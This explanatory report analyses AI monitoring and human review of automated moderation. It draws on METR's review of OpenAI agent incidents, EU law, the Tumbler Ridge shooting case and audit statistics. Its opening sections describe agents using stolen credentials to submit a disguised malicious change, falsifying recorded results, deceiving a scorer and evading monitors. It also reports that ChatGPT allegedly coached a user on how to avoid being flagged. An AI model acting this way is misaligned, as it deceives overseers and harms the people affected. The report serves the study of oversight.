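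In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless description. The model's report did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR then had another AI agent, a similar system, review the case. This second agent made the mistake worse by saying that the first report may have overstated the problem, partly because the other attacking agents had approved the change. METR saw no evidence that either system was lying.

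Claude's behaviour in one of Anthropic's incidents could mislead a monitor in the same way. Claude recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment was real, then convinced itself that the environment was simulated. A monitor that accepted this account would classify the action as a harmless exercise.

As with the AI moderator and auditor described earlier, a second monitor adds little if it misses the same cases as the first. A company needs to know how often its monitors miss the same case, as well as how often each one fails.

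Models can also sometimes evade monitors. Monitors depend on accurate records, which METR didn't always have. Agents had falsified some of the recorded results in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's findings unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

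### Whether people can read the reasoning

Much of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought. OpenAI says the models were very explicit about trying to deceive the scorer. METR found that agents were eager to change the record of their actions, but it found no evidence that they altered their reasoning to fool the scorer. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so the models would have less reason to make their reasoning look good.

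Some of the reasoning was easy to follow, such as one agent's "We've found other agents!" Other passages made little sense without a lot of context, and METR marked places where it was unsure what the original meant. The agents' messages to each other were often long strings of capitals and abbreviations.

If later models reason more briefly or in more private shorthand, a monitor would have to rely more on their actions. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic says that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance. Its tests before release had also failed to warn of misalignment as severe as in those incidents. A monitor that worked well on one model therefore needs to be tested again on newer ones.

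### Other signals and outside evaluators

The usual response to shared blind spots is to combine monitors with different kinds of evidence. The Hugging Face case supports this. A network scan, an outage, unusual account activity and Hugging Face's own defences each revealed part of the problem, and none depended on a model judging the agents' reasoning. OpenAI is now adding more sensors and tripwires, which raise an alert when an agent accesses something it has no legitimate reason to use. These signals also need protection, because agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security tool on 19 July.

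OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and they spent longer reasoning. So a company that can't examine every transcript closely could start with agents that have spent hours on tasks no model has solved.

Outside evaluators can question assumptions that a company's staff and models share. METR's requests for more data greatly improved the evidence, and Anthropic plans a METR review of its own incidents. But OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions with METR in advance. It could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to 30 passages. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, although it stands by its conclusions.

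METR's report doesn't confirm that OpenAI's new monitoring works, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope. METR has called for broader investigations that would also examine whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address it. These investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### What companies would need to measure

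To find out how far anyone can rely on AI monitors, companies or outside evaluators could publish:

1. **Coverage.** The share of agent activity that each monitor reads, with separate figures for training, evaluation, internal use and customers' use.
2. **Recall.** The share of staged incidents that the monitor catches. People who didn't build the monitor should design them, and should include kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
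3. **False alarms.** The number of alerts per day and the share that turn out to be real.
4. **Delay.** The time from the first bad action to the alert, from the alert to a person reading it, and from then until the agent stops. The slowest cases matter more than the average.
5. **Shared misses.** How often different monitors miss the same incident, and how often a person catches it.
6. **The value of the reasoning.** How much recall falls when the monitor can't read the chain of thought, measured again for each new model.
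7. **Response.** How often staff dismiss an alert that later proves to be real.

Staged incidents can show whether a monitor is reliable enough for known problems, though they can't fully represent what a future model might do. A monitor that caught all of 300 varied incidents would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar incidents, by the 3 ÷ n rule, where n is the number of incidents tested.

OpenAI could start by running its current monitor on its existing records of all research activity from May to July, including the weeks when nothing serious happened, and publishing every alert the monitor would have sent. This would show whether a warning before the breach would have been one of a handful of alerts that week or one of thousands.

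## Which decisions stay with people, and how to use their time

After a monitor or classifier raises an alert, someone has to decide whether to stop the agent, ban the user or call the police. European law requires human involvement in some of these decisions but sets almost no standard for how carefully a person must review each case. People also have to check the decisions that software makes alone. That work grows with the number of languages, rules and models a company covers, so it can stay large even when software handles nearly all the cases.

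### What European law requires

| Provision | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | The statement of reasons that a platform gives users must say whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision | Whether a person should have looked first |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on appeals, which can't rest "solely" on automated means | Whether anyone has to read each appeal, and for how long |
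| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them | Which moderation decisions are significant enough, and how much human involvement is enough |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of "high-risk" AI must design it so that people can understand, override and stop it | Whether the people overseeing it catch its mistakes |

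The first of these is a duty to disclose, so a platform can still remove a post without human review if it tells the user. Article 20(6) goes further, and also covers people who object when a platform leaves up a post they reported. Suppose software drafts 1,000 appeal decisions a day and a qualified manager opens ten of them. The manager is supervising the process, but software alone has effectively decided the other 990. Article 20(6) seems to forbid this, but it doesn't specify what the manager would have to do differently. This matters for Meta, which reportedly checks some appeals automatically.

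The GDPR right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Courts have started to examine what counts as human involvement. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that humans had played little more than a symbolic role when Uber closed some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A moderation score that reviewers almost always follow might count too, although the court wasn't ruling on moderation.

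Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article applies to high-risk AI. The listed high-risk uses include hiring, credit and policing, but not most content moderation. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

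None of these provisions sets a minimum time per case or a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch the software's mistakes.

### An account that OpenAI had already flagged

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The main events are fairly clear:

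1. **Software flagged the account.** In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection identified it for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.
2. **Staff reviewed it.** They had to decide whether to ban the account and whether to tell the police, as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister. About a dozen employees debated calling the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.
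3. **OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police.** Its rule was to refer a user only when there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It concluded that this case fell short.
4. **Software missed a second account.** OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.
5. **OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.** It also gave them the second account.

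The reviewers' recommendation is in dispute. The plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits include victims' families, survivors and the provincial government. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed its user was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Some complaints also allege that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team. OpenAI's chief strategy officer called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

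More of the evidence should soon be public. On 3 December the judge rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed and set 8 December as the date for filing largely unredacted complaints, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI argues in its defence that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). That helps to show that nobody could have predicted this particular attack, but it is less relevant to whether the police should have heard about her in June. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* cites a Mother Jones report that OpenAI banned the account for discussing an attack on a "famous real-world mall". A named target makes a threat more credible, though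 it doesn't show that an attack is imminent. It is also unclear what a referral would have achieved, since police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns.

The same magazine report says that ChatGPT later advised her, on the second account, to describe violence as fiction so that she would "never get flagged again". If so, detection worked only the first time.

The amount of material may also have made the judgement harder. The province and the school district say the full record contains more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 22 six-hour days to read it. The record was presumably shorter in June 2025. Even so, reviewers of accounts like this will often need software to find the relevant passages, and the software could miss something important.

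### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter, sent 16 days after the shooting, lists several changes. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The referral criteria no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

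O'Leary writes that OpenAI began working with the experts on its criteria "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. Global News asked when the rules changed and got no answer. The date matters because OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. It has since reviewed past cases, according to the office of Canada's AI minister. The office considers it too early to call the company's measures sufficient.

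A looser rule also has costs. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues that making AI companies liable for not reporting private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance. Suppose staff review 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and ten of the users would go on to attack someone:

| Rule | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Other people referred |
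|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 100 | 3 | 97 |
| Looser | 2,000 | 8 | 1,992 |

These numbers are invented, but they show what OpenAI would need to know to choose a rule. In this example, OpenAI would warn the police about five more attackers under the looser rule, but would also report 1,895 more people who wouldn't have hurt anyone. That may be acceptable if a report leads to a phone call from a mental health team, but much less so if it leads to an armed raid. OpenAI could estimate the number of extra referrals by applying both rules to the same past cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, but those don't show how often the company warns the police on its own initiative.

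OpenAI also says it had no legal duty to warn the police. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, cites a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. European law is stricter for services that host users' content. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires them to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including a likely future crime, even if the danger isn't imminent. It is less clear how far this applies to private conversations with a chatbot.

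On the day of the judge's order, 21 American prosecutors asked AI companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams, according to WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*. OpenAI already had people review this account, so the first request alone wouldn't have changed the outcome. The outcome depended more on the rule those people applied and who made the final decision.

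### How many decisions to audit

People also need to audit the routine cases that software decides. For a random sample, the number of checks needed to estimate precision with 95% confidence is roughly:

checks = 1.96² × precision × (1 − precision) ÷ margin²

If precision is about 95% and the company wants to know it to within one percentage point, it needs about 1,825 checks (3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0001). When the total number of decisions is large, it hardly affects the sample size, so a platform that makes 10 million decisions needs about the same sample as one that makes a billion.

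But one overall figure can hide a classifier that works badly for threats in Amharic. A company that wants a separate figure for each of 20 types of harm in each of 50 languages has 1,000 groups to audit:

| Margin | Checks per group | Checks for 1,000 groups | Reviewer-days at a minute per check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 1,825 | 1,825,000 | 5,069 |
| 2 points | 456 | 456,000 | 1,267 |
| 3 points | 203 | 203,000 | 564 |

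In a quarter with 60 working days, a team would need about 84 people for the first row, which a company the size of Meta could easily afford. If three experts each spent three minutes on every decision, the team would need about 760 people.

Finding the right people may be harder than paying for them. Each language needs 36,500 checks, however many speakers it has. At a minute per check, that is less than two people's work per quarter, but those people have to know the language and all 20 rules. A new rule adds 50 groups, and a new model may make the old results for every group out of date.

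The sample has to be larger when the software is less precise. At 80% precision, a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 6,150 checks. Among 1,000 such estimates, about 50 will be off by more than the margin by chance. A surprising result in one group is therefore a reason to draw a new sample before changing the model.

### Missed violations

Missed violations cost far more to measure than wrong flags. If one unflagged item in 10,000 is a violation, a reviewer has to check about a million random items to find 100. At a minute each, that would take about 2,800 reviewer-days. The result would still be uncertain by about 20% in either direction, because the margin depends on the number of misses found:

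relative margin ≈ 1.96 ÷ √misses found

Suppose the software correctly flagged 900,000 items and left a billion unflagged. The sample suggests that it missed about 100,000 violations, so its recall is about 90%, with a range of roughly 88% to 92%. That estimate is useful for the whole service, but repeating it for 1,000 groups would take a billion checks, or about 11,600 people working 240 days a year.

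Sampling more heavily from items that scored just below the threshold helps find only some of the misses. Suppose half of the misses are in the 1% of unflagged items with the highest scores. One in 200 of those items is then a violation, so a reviewer can find 50 misses in 10,000 checks. The other half are spread through the remaining 99%, where finding 50 still takes about 990,000 checks. The software gave these violations the lowest scores, so a company that skips them won't learn about the software's worst errors.

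Estimating recall from user reports takes less work. If users report 1,000 real violations and the software had already flagged 900 of them, recall on that group is 90%. But users don't report fraud they haven't recognised, and nobody may report abuse in a private group whose members approve of it. The platform would also have to leave flagged posts up long enough for users to report them, or run the software on a sample of posts without acting on its flags.

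People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If auditors also missed 30%, and about one check in 10,000 involved a violation, they would need over 1.4 million checks to find 100 violations. A company can measure its auditors' miss rate by adding known violations to their queue.

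### Where to send reviewers

Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions a day, 5,000 of them wrong, and staff have time to check 2,000. The error rates below are assumptions:

| What staff check | Share wrong | Mistakes found | What this misses |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The least confident decisions | 40% | 800 | Mistakes the software makes with high confidence |
| Account bans | 3% | 60 | Wrongly removed posts |
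| Appeals | 25% | 500 | Users who don't appeal |
| A random sample | 5% | 100 | Most mistakes, but no particular kind |

Checking uncertain cases corrects the most mistakes, but checking bans prevents more harm if a wrongful ban is more than about 13 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. Bans also take longer to review. If each one takes ten minutes instead of one, staff can check only 200 bans and find six mistakes, so a wrongful ban has to be about 133 times as harmful for checking bans to prevent more harm. A wrongful ban might be that harmful to someone who loses a business, but probably not to most users.

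Random checks correct few mistakes, but they are the only checks in the table that can show how well the software works overall. Suppose a fault makes it wrongly remove 1,000 posts a day with high confidence. None of them would appear in the queue of uncertain cases. A random sample of 500 decisions would contain about five of them and have a 99% chance of containing at least one. The company could therefore use a quarter of its reviewers' time to watch for such faults and the rest for appeals, severe cases and uncertain ones.

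PwC's plan to reserve people for appeals, borderline cases and oversight of the models probably puts them where they can correct the most mistakes. But reviewers who see only the cases a model sends them can't tell how it handles the rest, and reviewing no ordinary cases may also affect how well they judge.

### Reviewers who follow the model

A reviewer who sees the model's answer first often adopts it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 people who labelled text on subjects where more than one answer is plausible, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. The participants also tended to accept the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Using those labels to score language models made the models look significantly more accurate.

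Auditors who can see the model's answer could therefore overstate its precision, however many decisions they check. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of decisions and auditors accept half of those mistakes because they saw its answer. They would then measure 95% precision instead of 90%. With 1,825 checks, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, but the estimate would be five points too high.

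Experts defer too. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
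| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. If moderators behaved the same way and a model made 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, very experienced moderators would correct about 23 and inexperienced ones about 10. The rates may be quite different for moderation, where moderators often choose between two or three answers and can look up the rule.

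Companies can reduce reviewers' deference to the model by having them record their own decision before they see the model's. This adds little work to an audit. In daily work it may use up some of the time the suggestion was meant to save, so a company could reserve it for bans, police referrals and appeals. The company could also add test cases with deliberately wrong suggestions to the queue, without carrying out the resulting decisions, to see how often reviewers notice the errors. About 96 such cases are enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. A low rate would be good evidence that the human role is only symbolic, even if a person had approved every decision.

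### Whether skill fades

The best-known recent evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

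This is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the change came within months. But the study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload after AI arrived could explain part of the fall.

An older study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), suggests that some skills last better than others. It tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they had rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the usual displays. The second result is probably more relevant to moderation, which depends almost entirely on judgement, but neither study shows how quickly a moderator's judgement would decline.

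Moderators learn what ordinary speech in a community looks like partly by reading a lot of it. Someone who sees only suspected threats may start to read jokes as threats or treat serious threats as normal. Giving each reviewer some random, unlabelled cases every day would provide both practice and audit data. A company could test whether this works by assigning some reviewers only hard cases and others a mixture, then giving both groups the same blind test every few months.

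### When automation doesn't save money

PwC warns that AI isn't always cheaper than human reviewers. Its evidence is that Microsoft withdrew some internal access to AI tools because of the cost, and that Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Both examples concern tools for staff, so they are weak evidence about moderation, where a small model can screen a million short posts for about a dollar.

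The cost of auditing is a better reason for caution. When a group contains only a few thousand decisions, the sample can be smaller, but it becomes a larger share of the total:

checks = 1,825 ÷ (1 + 1,824 ÷ decisions in the group)

Suppose two platforms each spread their decisions evenly over 1,000 groups, pay reviewers $20 an hour and want a one-point margin every quarter. A check takes a minute:

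| | Large platform | Small platform |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decisions per quarter | 9,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Cost if people make every decision | $3,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Decisions to audit if software makes them | 1,517,000 | 603,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $506,000 | $201,000 |
| Saving before paying for the software | $2,494,000 | $99,000 |

The large platform would almost certainly save money. The small one would have $99,000 a quarter to pay for the model, the engineers who maintain it and the appeals that its mistakes cause. It could cut the cost of the audit to about $55,000 by accepting a three-point margin, but it would then estimate less precisely how often its software wrongly removes posts.
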